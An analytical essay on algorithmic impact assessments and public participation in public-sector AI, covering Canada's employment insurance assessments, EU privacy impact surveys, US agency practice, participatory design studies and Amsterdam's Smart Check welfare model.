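
Canadian departments publish their completed questionnaires with the points for each answer, so readers can check how a system got its rating. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model for employment insurance, which supports people who have lost their jobs. The department had a backlog of old claims to recalculate. The model predicted whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the department could close the "no change" cases and concentrate on the others.

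The answers earned 27 risk points:

| Questions about | Answers that scored | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The project | Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | 3 |
| The decision | It concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Impact | The system replaces a human decision (3); effects are reversible (1) and brief (1); "little to no impact" in four areas (4) | 9 |
| Data | Personal information (4) from several sources (4), used in decisions about the same people (2); four smaller items (4) | 14 |

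More than half the points came from questions about data. The effect on claimants' finances added one point, the same as the effect on the environment, because the department chose "little to no impact" for both. It explained that the model identified no-change claims with 90% accuracy. Claimants wrongly put in that group would lose an estimated median of $300 and an average of $900. Some claimants would have rated a $900 loss as a larger impact. The department also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable.

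The score put the system in Level II, the second lowest of four levels, which brought these duties:

- get an outside check, for example from an expert in another government body or a university
- post a plain-language notice wherever people use the service
- give a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies a benefit
- document the system's design and functions for staff training

The department did not need a human to make each decision, a contingency plan or special approval to operate.

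Two questions about consultation were worth a point each. The department had consulted five internal groups: data governance, legal services, programme policy, communications, and the access to information and privacy office. It answered "No" to the question about external stakeholders, and went ahead without consulting claimants, their representatives or anyone else outside government. It also had no mechanism for collecting feedback from the system's users.

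The project description says the model "has been used" to sort the claims, although other answers use the future tense. If the department had already run the model, consulting claimants then could not have changed how it treated their cases.

### A lower rating for a similar system

The same official later completed a newer version of the questionnaire for a closely related model. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows that this model scored 30 points but was rated only Level I, the lowest level. This is probably because the scale had grown. On the 126-point scale in a 2024 copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance, 30 points is 24%, just under the 25% limit for Level I. The official also changed the answer on public scrutiny from "Yes" to "No", which lowered the score by three points. At Level I, the department no longer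 had to get an outside check or notify claimants.

The newer form requires more explanation, but the department answered six different questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. Two of those questions were about why the effects on people's rights, and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, would be slight, which a smaller backlog does not explain. The department wrote "No trade-offs" when asked about trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. It still acknowledged that the model could wrongly close the case of someone owed money, but it left out the dollar estimates. It consulted the same five internal groups and nobody outside.

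The second project did have useful safeguards. Staff would check a random sample of the no-change claims by hand, and an officer would recalculate any claim that a client asked about. The department does not attribute either safeguard to the assessment, and neither questionnaire records any change made because of an assessment. The published results could easily miss such a change, because a department completes two versions and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to publish the later one as the final result. A reader would need both versions to see what the first round of questions changed.

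In the 2024 copy, consultation was worth only 2 of the 46 points for reducing risk. The Secretariat later raised it to 10. The second employment insurance project had 29 points and needed about 37 for a deduction from its risk score, so an extra point for talking to claimants would not have changed its rating.

### Who checks the answers

From Level II upwards, a department must publish its expert review, or a summary of it, before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks the reviewer to check the department's answers against other documents and, if there are discrepancies, to stop until the department has dealt with them. The suggested documents include a list of the stakeholders consulted and a summary of what they said. A conscientious reviewer could therefore find out if the "external stakeholders" consulted were,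 for example, only software companies.

But the department's own answers decide whether it needs a reviewer. A department that underestimates its risks can be assigned to Level I, where the directive does not require a review. A critical reader of the second employment insurance form would surely have noticed the repeated paragraph.

The guide recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on the review "where possible". These people would have trouble qualifying as the official reviewer, who normally needs at least five years' relevant work experience and a security clearance. A researcher from a labour union or advocacy group could qualify, but the department picks the reviewer, and below Level IV it needs only one expert.

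### How many assessments exist, and who uses them

Departments were slow to submit assessments. Soon after the directive took effect, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one had come in, from the Treasury Board itself. By 2024 there were 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, published that August by the World Privacy Forum, a research group.

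Departments have continued to add assessments to the Open Government Portal. The immigration department posted one on facial recognition for passports, along with a peer review, in August 2025, and another on a system for study permit extensions that November. Even so, 22 is small compared with the 409 systems in Canada's later AI register. Many of those systems play no part in decisions about clients and need no assessment, so the gap does not measure non-compliance.

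An official who oversees the process told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years. The official said that information technology staff had often written the early ones alone, and that quality rose when lawyers and subject experts joined them. The official also thought that departments did better when they worked with the Treasury Board team, which is optional. These observations are plausible because the official has read the assessments, but the official is also responsible for the process. They concern the involvement of a wider mix of officials, and would be true even if no department had spoken to a client.

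Affected people can still benefit once an assessment is public. Kaye interviewed Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process but uses the documents to find out how the government sorts his clients' applications. When the department published its assessment of a tool for work permits, it unexpectedly also published an analysis of how the tool affected different groups. Tao and other lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how the tool categorised applicants. They can use such information to challenge a decision, but they got it too late to give their clients a say in the tool's design.

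### Three assessments out of 79

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, more directly requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned, though only "where appropriate". A separate regulation applies closely similar rules to the EU's own institutions, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces them. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports how well the institutions complied.

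The EDPS sent a questionnaire to 72 institutions. It asked most of them for their last two assessments and the three largest for their last ten, and received 79 assessments in total. Only three documented that the institution had consulted representatives of the people whose data it would process, while 45 documented some input from the institution's data protection officer, an internal adviser on privacy law. In 37, the institution had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights and freedoms, often because it had concentrated on information security.

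Some institutions may have asked people without recording it, or asked individuals directly. The EDPS also requested only assessments that institutions had not referred to it for advice, which may have left out the riskiest projects. It says the survey covered administrative data and excluded police and judicial work. But that scope makes the low figure harder to excuse, because in many cases the people concerned would have been the institutions' own staff. An earlier survey, EDPS (2020), had found that institutions mostly assessed personnel and computer systems. An institution can get its employees' views through the staff committee, whereas a council usually has to find and recruit benefit claimants before it can ask for theirs.

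The words "where appropriate" help explain why organisations do not consult people. The European authorities' 2017 guidelines accept that consultation may be disproportionate or impracticable, or may reveal confidential business plans. A data protection officer quoted in the 2020 survey gave another reason, which was that colleagues saw data processing as "something ethereal" with no direct effect on people's lives.

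Institutions can miss effects that an outsider would notice quickly. Several had assessed security cameras at buildings on likely routes for political demonstrations. Almost none mentioned that filming might discourage people from protesting, even though guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor raised the point. Talking for an hour with a protest organiser might have been enough to get this effect into the assessments.

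García Sánchez found that bad templates always led to bad assessments. The best results came from checklists with written instructions and examples, especially where officials had to give reasons for each box they ticked. The employment insurance forms suggest, however, that requiring reasons achieves little if officials can paste the same ones into every box and nobody objects.

A common European template may at least make the omission easier to see. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, has a separate heading for the views of data subjects or their representatives. The board describes the template's contents as the minimum that organisations should always document. It published the draft in April and took comments until 9 June (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public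 consultation*). An auditor could search hundreds of completed templates for an empty box under that heading much faster than they could read each one for signs of consultation. But organisations can use another method, and they decide for themselves whether to publish the result. Only eight of the institutions in the 2024 survey had a policy of publishing their assessments.

### Assessing rights under newer rules

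The EU's AI Act adds a separate assessment of fundamental rights, which has no comparable record of practice yet. The Act requires the EU's AI Office to prepare a template questionnaire for it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, argues that public participation in these assessments will need extra money, and that authorities should review them before harm occurs, not only afterwards. The need for money applies to any participation requirement, because an agency that has to consult claimants without a budget for it may only be able to afford a form on its website.

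The Netherlands has more experience. In its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a team from different professions discusses why the government wants an algorithm, what data and method it would use, how staff would act on the output, and which rights are at stake. The team can stop at the first topic if the reasons are poor, which is less likely under a points system.

The Dutch government piloted the method, and its evaluation (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) recommends wider use. It also recommends better coordination between public bodies, particularly where several municipalities use the same algorithm, and clearer guidance on how FRAIA relates to the many other assessments officials must complete. Sharing an assessment would save small municipalities work, but it could weaken participation in the same way as a shared contract.

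### Unfinished and unpublished in the United States

By early 2026, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had not completed the required impact assessment for any of the nine high-impact uses of AI in its 2025 inventory. According to Weslan Hansen of the trade publication MeriTalk, the systems' tasks include matching faces and other biometric data across large datasets, translating languages and tracking vehicles. Other parts of the Justice Department with high-impact AI reported that their work was also still in progress.

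The FBI was not yet in breach, because agencies had until April 2026. However, the previous federal rule had required assessments of AI that affected people's rights by December 2024, unless an agency obtained an extension or a waiver. Some of the nine systems may be newer than that deadline. For any that the FBI was already using, the assessment would come after deployment, and anyone consulted would be commenting on a system the bureau relied on.

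The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed assessments but would not release them. In March 2026, two groups asked for records on how it used AI to assess chemicals, including tools for screening seven substances. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), a press release from one of the groups, reports that the agency found only its public inventory and its "Final Impact assessments". The EPA withheld the assessments under the deliberative process privilege, which protects officials' internal advice before a decision. The groups announced an appeal in September.

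The agency has an argument, because officials may write more frankly about a system's faults if the public will not read what they write. But the privilege fits poorly with final assessments of tools the agency has already deployed. Even if the appeal succeeds, the assessments may reveal little about participation, since federal rules do not require them to include users' views. Keeping a participation record secret would defeat much of its purpose, because participants could not check whether officials had reported their objections correctly.

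### Patients in the room

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed an assessment with public participation built into it. It designed the process for the NHS AI Lab, which was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans that companies and researchers could use to develop AI. Anyone who wanted the data would go through seven steps:

1. The applicants describe the system, who it might affect and what could go wrong.
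2. A data access committee filters the applications.
3. The applicants attend a workshop, where a panel of patients and members of the public discusses the possible benefits and harms.
4. The applicants revise their assessment in light of the discussion.
5. The committee decides whether to grant access, partly on the basis of the assessment.
6. The platform publishes the assessment.
7. The applicants update it as the project changes.

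Patients would therefore speak to the people building the product before the committee made its decision. Developers would have a strong reason to listen, because they needed the scans and the committee could deny them access. The Canadian department, by contrast, already had its data and its model, and would have gained one point for consulting outsiders.

The committee still made the decision, and the applicants did the rewriting, so they could tone down what they had heard. The process also gave patients no say in whether their own hospital later bought the finished product. For a council buying claims software, the nearest equivalent would be to require vendors to appear before a claimants' panel before they could use the council's records to develop or test a model.

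*Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote after working with the NHS AI Lab to trial such assessments, calls them a useful tool for accountability and discusses what to consider before using them more widely. This is the designers' own judgement. A list of products that developers changed after a workshop, or of applicants the committee turned away, would be stronger evidence.

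### Defensible paperwork or an early question?

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst predicted many of these problems in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Selbst reasons that only the developer knows enough about a system to assess it, so any rule has to leave the developer considerable discretion. A company's managers and lawyers will tend to use that discretion to limit cost and legal liability. The company may then produce an assessment that is easy to defend, whether or not it has looked hard for harm. Much of this argument also applies to public agencies, which have backlogs and limited budgets and want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

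*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that even an honest assessor may measure the wrong thing. Assessors construct an "impact" so that an organisation can measure and manage it, and the result can differ greatly from the harm people experience. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that promises its face recognition software's accuracy will differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. The company can keep that promise without ever finding out how repeated misidentification affects people or what they lose as a result.

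The employment insurance estimate has the same weakness. A median loss of $300 doesn't show whether a claimant had fallen behind on rent. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that assessments need knowledge from affected communities as well as from experts. If they are right, leaving claimants out makes the assessment both less accurate and less democratic.

Selbst still wants to keep assessments, because their second purpose is to record what developers knew and decided. Regulators and the public can learn from that record even if the developer was mainly protecting itself. The Canadian forms support this, since without them outsiders would probably not know that the department had estimated claimants' losses or that it had consulted nobody outside government.

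Defenders also reply that an assessment makes officials consider effects on people while they can still change the design. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), participants expected to use a template to guide design as well as to show compliance before launch. This is a reasonable hope, but it is only a prediction of how they would use the template. Researchers could test it by comparing early and late versions of the same assessments, or similar projects with and without an assessment.

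A participation requirement would also change officials' incentive to answer honestly. The Canadian department could admit that it had consulted no outsiders because it lost only one point by doing so. If the same answer blocked the project, officials would have a strong reason to hold a meeting, and nearly as strong a reason to describe some earlier meeting as consultation.

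## Does involving users lead to better systems?

Users tend to like a system somewhat more when they have helped design it. There is much weaker evidence that the system works better or treats people more fairly, and hardly any on whether users stop bad projects. Supporters who say that a participation requirement would improve public AI therefore need to say which of four outcomes they mean:

- **Accuracy or fit:** the system does its job well in the conditions where people use it.
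- **Fairness:** its errors and burdens do not fall unjustly on particular groups.
- **Acceptance:** users are satisfied with it, trust it or are willing to use it.
- **Decisions not to build:** the agency drops a system that would have done more harm than good.

Fairness, accuracy and user acceptance can conflict. If claimants persuade a council to remove postcodes from its risk scores, the scores may become fairer but less accurate. Claimants might also accept a system that wrongly delays many payments, because they trust the people who helped design it.

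### Forty years of software studies

Most of the evidence comes from software that organisations built for their own staff. Early reviews were discouraging. In 1984 Ives and Olson found a positive effect of user involvement in only 36% of 22 studies, and in 1995 Cavaye found one in 37% of 19 later studies.

*A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) examined 87 studies from 1980 to 2012 and found that most linked user involvement to system success. The abstract counts 52 studies as positive, 12 as negative and 23 as uncertain, while the main text gives 59, 7 and 21. But a count like this gives small studies the same weight as large ones, and does not show how much involvement helped.

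*The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (Jun He and William King, 2008) is a meta-analysis that combines the sizes of effects from 82 studies. He and King judged participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It had a stronger effect on users' attitudes and behaviour (roughly, acceptance) than on productivity (closer to fit). Neither category covers fairness to people outside the organisation. He and King also found that the effects on attitudes were similar to those in research on participation in management generally, but that the effects on productivity were smaller in software.

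They concluded that participation alone may not be enough, and that different aims need different methods. An organisation that wants acceptance should get users psychologically involved, and one that wants productivity should make sure developers learn what users know about the work. A council could easily achieve one without the other. Caseworkers might leave a meeting feeling that managers had listened, even though nobody had asked them which income records were usually out of date.

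An older meta-analysis, *The effect of user engagement on system success* (Hwang and Thorn, 1999), gives slightly more support for a link between participation and quality. It combined 25 studies and found that participation had a moderate positive correlation with system quality, use and satisfaction. Newer syntheses also find mostly positive correlations, but they rely largely on the same kind of survey.

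The users in this research are mainly operators and sometimes their managers, so it provides very little evidence about affected people such as claimants. Even operators may not all gain equally from being involved. One study in Bano and Zowghi's review found that greater involvement did not make lower-level staff, or people who used systems for routine transactions, more satisfied. Much of the work of administering benefits consists of routine transactions.

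### Why a correlation may not be a cause

Projects that involve users may succeed more often only because well-run agencies are more likely both to involve users and to build good systems. Suppose, as an invented example, that well-run agencies succeed in 80% of their software projects and badly run ones in 40%, whether or not users participate. Suppose too that well-run agencies involve users in 75% of their projects and badly run ones in 25%. A researcher who surveyed 100 projects from each kind of agency would find that 70% of projects with participation had succeeded, against 50% of those without. That 20-point gap would be due entirely to differences in management.

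The bias can also make participation look less effective than it is. Bano and Zowghi note that a project's complexity and uncertainty affect how much user involvement it needs. If agencies mostly involve users in their hardest projects, those projects may fail more often than others even though participation helped.

Many studies also measure success by asking users whether they are satisfied. These may be the same people who took part in the design, and people who have given their time to a project have some reason to think it went well. Satisfaction can also depend heavily on who asks and in what setting. Certified health records, for example, scored much better in vendors' tests than among physicians at work. He and King suspect that participation's effect on attitudes may largely reflect how strongly academics and consultants have promoted it.

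Failed projects are less likely to appear in published research, since a company that held workshops and then scrapped the software has little reason to invite researchers in. Bano and Zowghi may have made the results look even better by leaving out studies that treated involvement as one of many factors in a project's success or failure. Those studies were the most likely to show whether other factors explained the outcome.

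Experiments avoid most of these problems, but only 11 of the 87 studies were experiments, while 46 were surveys. Two experiments from 1997 seem to answer the question that a participation requirement raises. *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development* (Hunton and Beeler, 1997) reported a 19-month field experiment with 516 accounting clerks. Some had no say in a new application, some could give opinions that had no influence, and some could influence the result. Clerks whose opinions had no influence reportedly improved more in attitude than those with no say, but not in performance. Clerks with influence improved most on both.

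*Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness* (Hunton and Price, 1997) reports a randomised experiment with 144 data-entry clerks who worked on the design of a payroll screen. Clerks who had more say were more satisfied and performed better.

If these results were sound, a sham consultation could make people like a system without making them better at using it. But the first author of both papers, James Hunton, was later found to have committed research misconduct. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) reports that an investigation by Bentley University, his later employer, concluded that he had fabricated data in two papers and might have destroyed evidence. Retraction Watch later counted 37 retractions of his work.

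*MIS Quarterly* lists the larger of the two 1997 experiments without a retraction notice. But the American Accounting Association alone retracted 25 of Hunton's articles, written between 1996 and 2013, according to Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*. The retractions don't prove that he invented the 1997 data, but the case for participation should not rest on those experiments until other researchers have replicated them.

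### What a trial would have to randomise

A trial could not simply compare people who attend a workshop with people who stay at home. The two groups would differ in other ways, and in any case both would end up with the same system. Researchers would have to randomise whole purchases:

1. They recruit councils that plan to buy similar software but have not chosen a product.
2. A lottery assigns each council to one of two groups. In one, claimants and caseworkers help decide whether to buy and what to specify. Councils in the other spend the same time and money on extra expert review, so that the trial does not merely show that more attention helps.
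3. Auditors who do not know which group a council was in measure wrongly delayed payments and compare them across groups of claimants. They also survey claimants who took no part in the design.
4. The researchers count every council in its original group, including those that bought nothing.

This trial would test participation, but to test a participation requirement, researchers would have to randomise the rule itself, so that some agencies had to file a participation record before buying and others did not. Some agencies under the rule might hold sham meetings, and the results should include those agencies because their response is part of the rule's effect. A government could run such a trial fairly cheaply by introducing the requirement in a few agencies at a time, in random order.

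A study comparing purchases with and without user participation would need a large sample. If agencies normally drop 20% of planned systems and participation raised this to 30%, researchers would need nearly 300 purchases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single country may not make that many comparable purchases over several years.

### A food charity's voting models

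Participatory AI has produced detailed case studies but few comparisons. In one of the best measured studies, *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food from shops and canteens with organisations such as food pantries, and finds volunteers to deliver it. Staff made the matches by hand, sometimes more than 100 each in a day, and often chose whatever was convenient. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly, but fairer matches might mean longer drives for volunteers.

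Over a year, 23 participants drawn from staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped decide how to balance these aims. The procedure worked as follows:

1. The researchers took a list of relevant factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and how recently the recipient had received food.
2. Each participant repeatedly chose between two possible recipients. From these choices, software estimated how much weight the person gave each factor.
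3. Participants could also set the weights directly. They then picked whichever of the two models represented them better.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible recipients. With 100 candidates, a model's first choice got 99 points, its second got 98 and its last got none.
5. The software added up the points, giving some groups of participants more weight than others, and recommended the recipients with the highest totals. A member of staff made the final choice.

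Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that staff had allocated in 2018. The inequality index in the table is 0 if every organisation received the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation received them all.

| Measure | Staff's choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
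| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the test, the algorithm was fairer than the staff and shortened the drives. But the test does not show how much of the improvement came from participation. The researchers compared the algorithm with busy staff and with random choice, which scored 32 on the inequality index. They did not compare it with an algorithm that a programmer had written without users' input to favour nearby organisations in poorer areas. Such an algorithm might have done just as well. The test also could not show whether volunteers would have agreed to make the deliveries.

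Participation revealed things a programmer might not have known. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about travel time, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs equal weight. Staff also found that they disagreed with one another, for instance about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations. One employee favoured poorer areas when she set the weights directly, but her choices between pairs of recipients gave more weight to travel time. She decided that the model based on those choices was closer to how she worked in practice. So the way a researcher asks about people's priorities can change which values end up in the software.

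All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. Her loss of trust may have been justified, and an agency that shows participants how it makes decisions should expect some of them to react similarly.

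The people who would eat the food took no part, and staff from the recipient organisations represented them. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the people receiving the food usually did not know how it reached them, and the charity did not have their contact details. A council could use much the same argument to replace benefit claimants with advice workers, even though people who know claimants are not especially good at guessing their views. Participation also fell over the year, and only 15 of the 23 participants completed all the individual sessions.

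Later projects have rarely offered a better comparison. Mushkani and colleagues list nine participatory AI projects, including WeBuildAI, and describe what each achieved. For example, they list a healthcare project as having "reduced diagnostic bias", without saying by how much or compared with what.

One project on the list did compare a participatory design with an ordinary one. Anthropic, an AI company, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues reported that the public's version showed less social bias than Anthropic's and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This is evidence about fairness and accuracy, but it comes from a general chatbot, not a system that makes decisions about the people who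 took part.

Comparisons like this are still rare, and they would be hard to combine even if there were more. Delgado and colleagues found that participatory AI projects vary widely and have no shared set of principles. A council would learn little about either a two-hour workshop or a year of model-building from an average of their effects.

### Patients in medical research

Medical research has more experiments on involvement, and some experience of making it a condition of funding. Britain's National Institute for Health Research expects the researchers it funds to involve patients actively. This is one reason such involvement has surged in British clinical trials, according to *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018). That suggests a funding condition can increase involvement, though it does not show how much of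 that involvement gives patients any influence.

Crocker and colleagues reviewed studies comparing recruitment to trials with and without patient or public involvement. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that more people joined or stayed in a trial when patients or the public were involved.

| Outcome | Studies | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment, randomised studies only | 7 | 1.16 | 1.01 to 1.34 |
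| Enrolment, all studies | 19 | 1.87 | 1.25 to 2.80 |
| Retention, randomised studies only | 3 | 1.16 | 0.33 to 4.14 |

The first figure is the most reliable. It implies that if 100 out of 1,000 patients would normally enrol, about 14 more would do so, with a plausible range from one to 30. The retention studies were too few and too inconsistent to show whether involvement helped people stay enrolled.

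Including the non-randomised studies sharply raises the estimate for enrolment, possibly because of the selection problem. Crocker and colleagues rated all but one of these studies as having a serious risk of bias, and the other as having a critical risk. But the types of involvement also differed. The randomised studies mostly tested whether patients or the public could improve the information given to potential recruits, which is like asking claimants to improve the wording of a letter. Researchers evaluated more ambitious involvement mainly with weaker methods. The higher estimate could therefore mean that deeper involvement works better, that weaker studies exaggerate the effect, or both.

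Two of the non-randomised studies show how much the results varied. In Arizona, Catholic churches helped plan and run recruitment for a diabetes prevention trial among Mexican Americans, and the odds of enrolling were over 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In Michigan, churches tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes and did less than half as well as the health service. The researchers there suggested that people might not want their fellow churchgoers to know about their illness. Benefit claimants may have similar worries about a panel that meets in their own neighbourhood.

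Involvement helped much more when at least one of the people involved had experience of the illness in question (odds ratio 3.14, compared with 1.07 in the other studies). This supports recruiting claimants rather than members of the general public. However, the comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Most of the 19 enrolment studies also combined involvement with other changes, such as a professionally made video.

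Enrolment shows that patients accept a trial, but a badly designed trial can recruit quickly. Crocker and colleagues found no study that tested whether involving patients in choosing the research question or designing the trial affects enrolment or retention. The best evidence from medicine is therefore about the kind of involvement that changes a trial least.

### Power and process in environmental decisions

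Environmental decisions are in some ways closer to a council's choice of software, because residents may influence whether a project goes ahead and then have to live with the result. In *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford examined 239 American cases of public participation in such decisions. They read published accounts and rated each case against five goals, including better decisions, less conflict and more trust in institutions.

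Intensive methods such as negotiation and mediation tended to do better than public hearings. Cases also went better when the agency responded to participants, when participants were motivated and deliberated well, and when they had some control over the process. These features mattered more than the type of issue or the level of prior conflict. But some groups reached agreement by leaving out certain people or avoiding difficult subjects. A claimants' panel could likewise agree on the wording of letters because nobody had asked whether to score claims.

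In *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?* (2023), Jens Newig and colleagues analysed 305 cases from 22 Western democracies to see how strongly each decision protected the environment. Giving participants power over the decision was the most consistent predictor of stronger protection. If the same holds for software, it is another reason to judge participation by what people could change.

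Both studies rely on cases that somebody chose to write up, and neither assigned participation at random. An agency that shares power with residents may already care more about the environment than one that refuses to. The outcome Newig and colleagues measured also depends on what participants want. Residents who value clean water may use their power to protect it, but claimants and caseworkers could use theirs to demand conflicting changes to a benefits system.

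### The systems nobody built

Research on software provides the least evidence about decisions not to build a system. The food charity, for example, had already decided it wanted an algorithm when Lee and colleagues brought in its volunteers and donors. If the main benefit of participation came from stopping a few very bad projects early, a study of finished systems would miss it.

A cancelled project is not necessarily a success, however. A council that drops risk scoring spares some claimants an unnecessary review, but it may miss more overpayments or have to demand full evidence from every claimant. To judge the decision, researchers would need to know what the system would have done. They could run it on old claims without acting on the scores, and compare its errors with those of the council's actual procedure.

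A cheaper test could show whether users can tell bad proposals from good ones. Researchers could give panels of claimants and caseworkers the original plans for systems that other councils have since used and evaluated, without revealing the results. If the panels rejected the harmful systems more often than the useful ones, that would be evidence that participation improves decisions about what to build. If they rejected both equally often, a requirement that gave users a veto would reduce the number of systems built without improving the selection.

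## What did participation change in public AI projects?

In 2022 a council of welfare claimants told the city of Amsterdam to stop developing a model that scored benefit applications. The city carried on, tried the model on real applicants in 2023, and dropped it within months. One project can't show whether claimants usually judge such models well. Journalists and researchers also tend to write about public AI projects that failed or caused controversy, so published cases show what participation can change, but not how often it does.

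### A welfare model built under a duty to consult

Amsterdam already had a duty to hear from claimants when it began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), a municipal ordinance, had set up a Participation Council of up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for individual claimants, and most of the rest were for claimants' organisations. The Participation Council could offer advice without being asked. The city's executive had to explicitly consider that advice, but did not have to follow it or answer it in writing.

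When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted an AI system called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since claimants have to repay benefits they should not have received.

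The system worked as follows:

1. The city trained an algorithm on the results of 3,400 past investigations.
2. The algorithm learned which of 15 characteristics were linked to applications that deserved investigation. These included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age.
3. It gave each new application a risk score, and flagged those scoring above 0.56.
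4. One employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The training data had weaknesses unrelated to participation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that staff had labelled more than half of the past cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that these labels were open to interpretation.

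### What the claimants asked for

Fraud investigators and data scientists worked on Smart Check together for years. The Participation Council first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began.

Over three meetings, the claimants and their representatives got the city to use fewer variables than it had planned and to leave out some that could introduce bias, such as age. But the Participation Council mainly wanted the city to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After that it took no part in the development.

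The 3% figure does not settle the argument, because Smart Check looked for significant errors in applications, not only fraud. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates also thought the city should deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demand for documents and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who informally advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Claimants could have proposed such alternatives in 2019, while the city was choosing a problem to solve, but by late 2021 they were responding to a model designed to catch incorrect applications.

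### How the model treated different groups

The city also had to decide what it meant by fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
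| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose to equalise the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which kind of unfairness matters most, and claimants have at least as much right as data scientists to be heard on that.

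Officials first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The data scientists then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, which largely closed that gap. In the live pilot the bias returned in the opposite direction:

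| Who screened applications | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men, and people with non-Dutch nationality |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that the reweighting made this worse. The city told the journalists that it had not checked for bias against applicants with children. Van der Vliet, who in the 1970s helped found a group for women on welfare, might well have asked about parents if the Participation Council had still been involved.

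The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying which applications needed investigating. A higher threshold for flagging might have fixed the excess, but not necessarily the bias.

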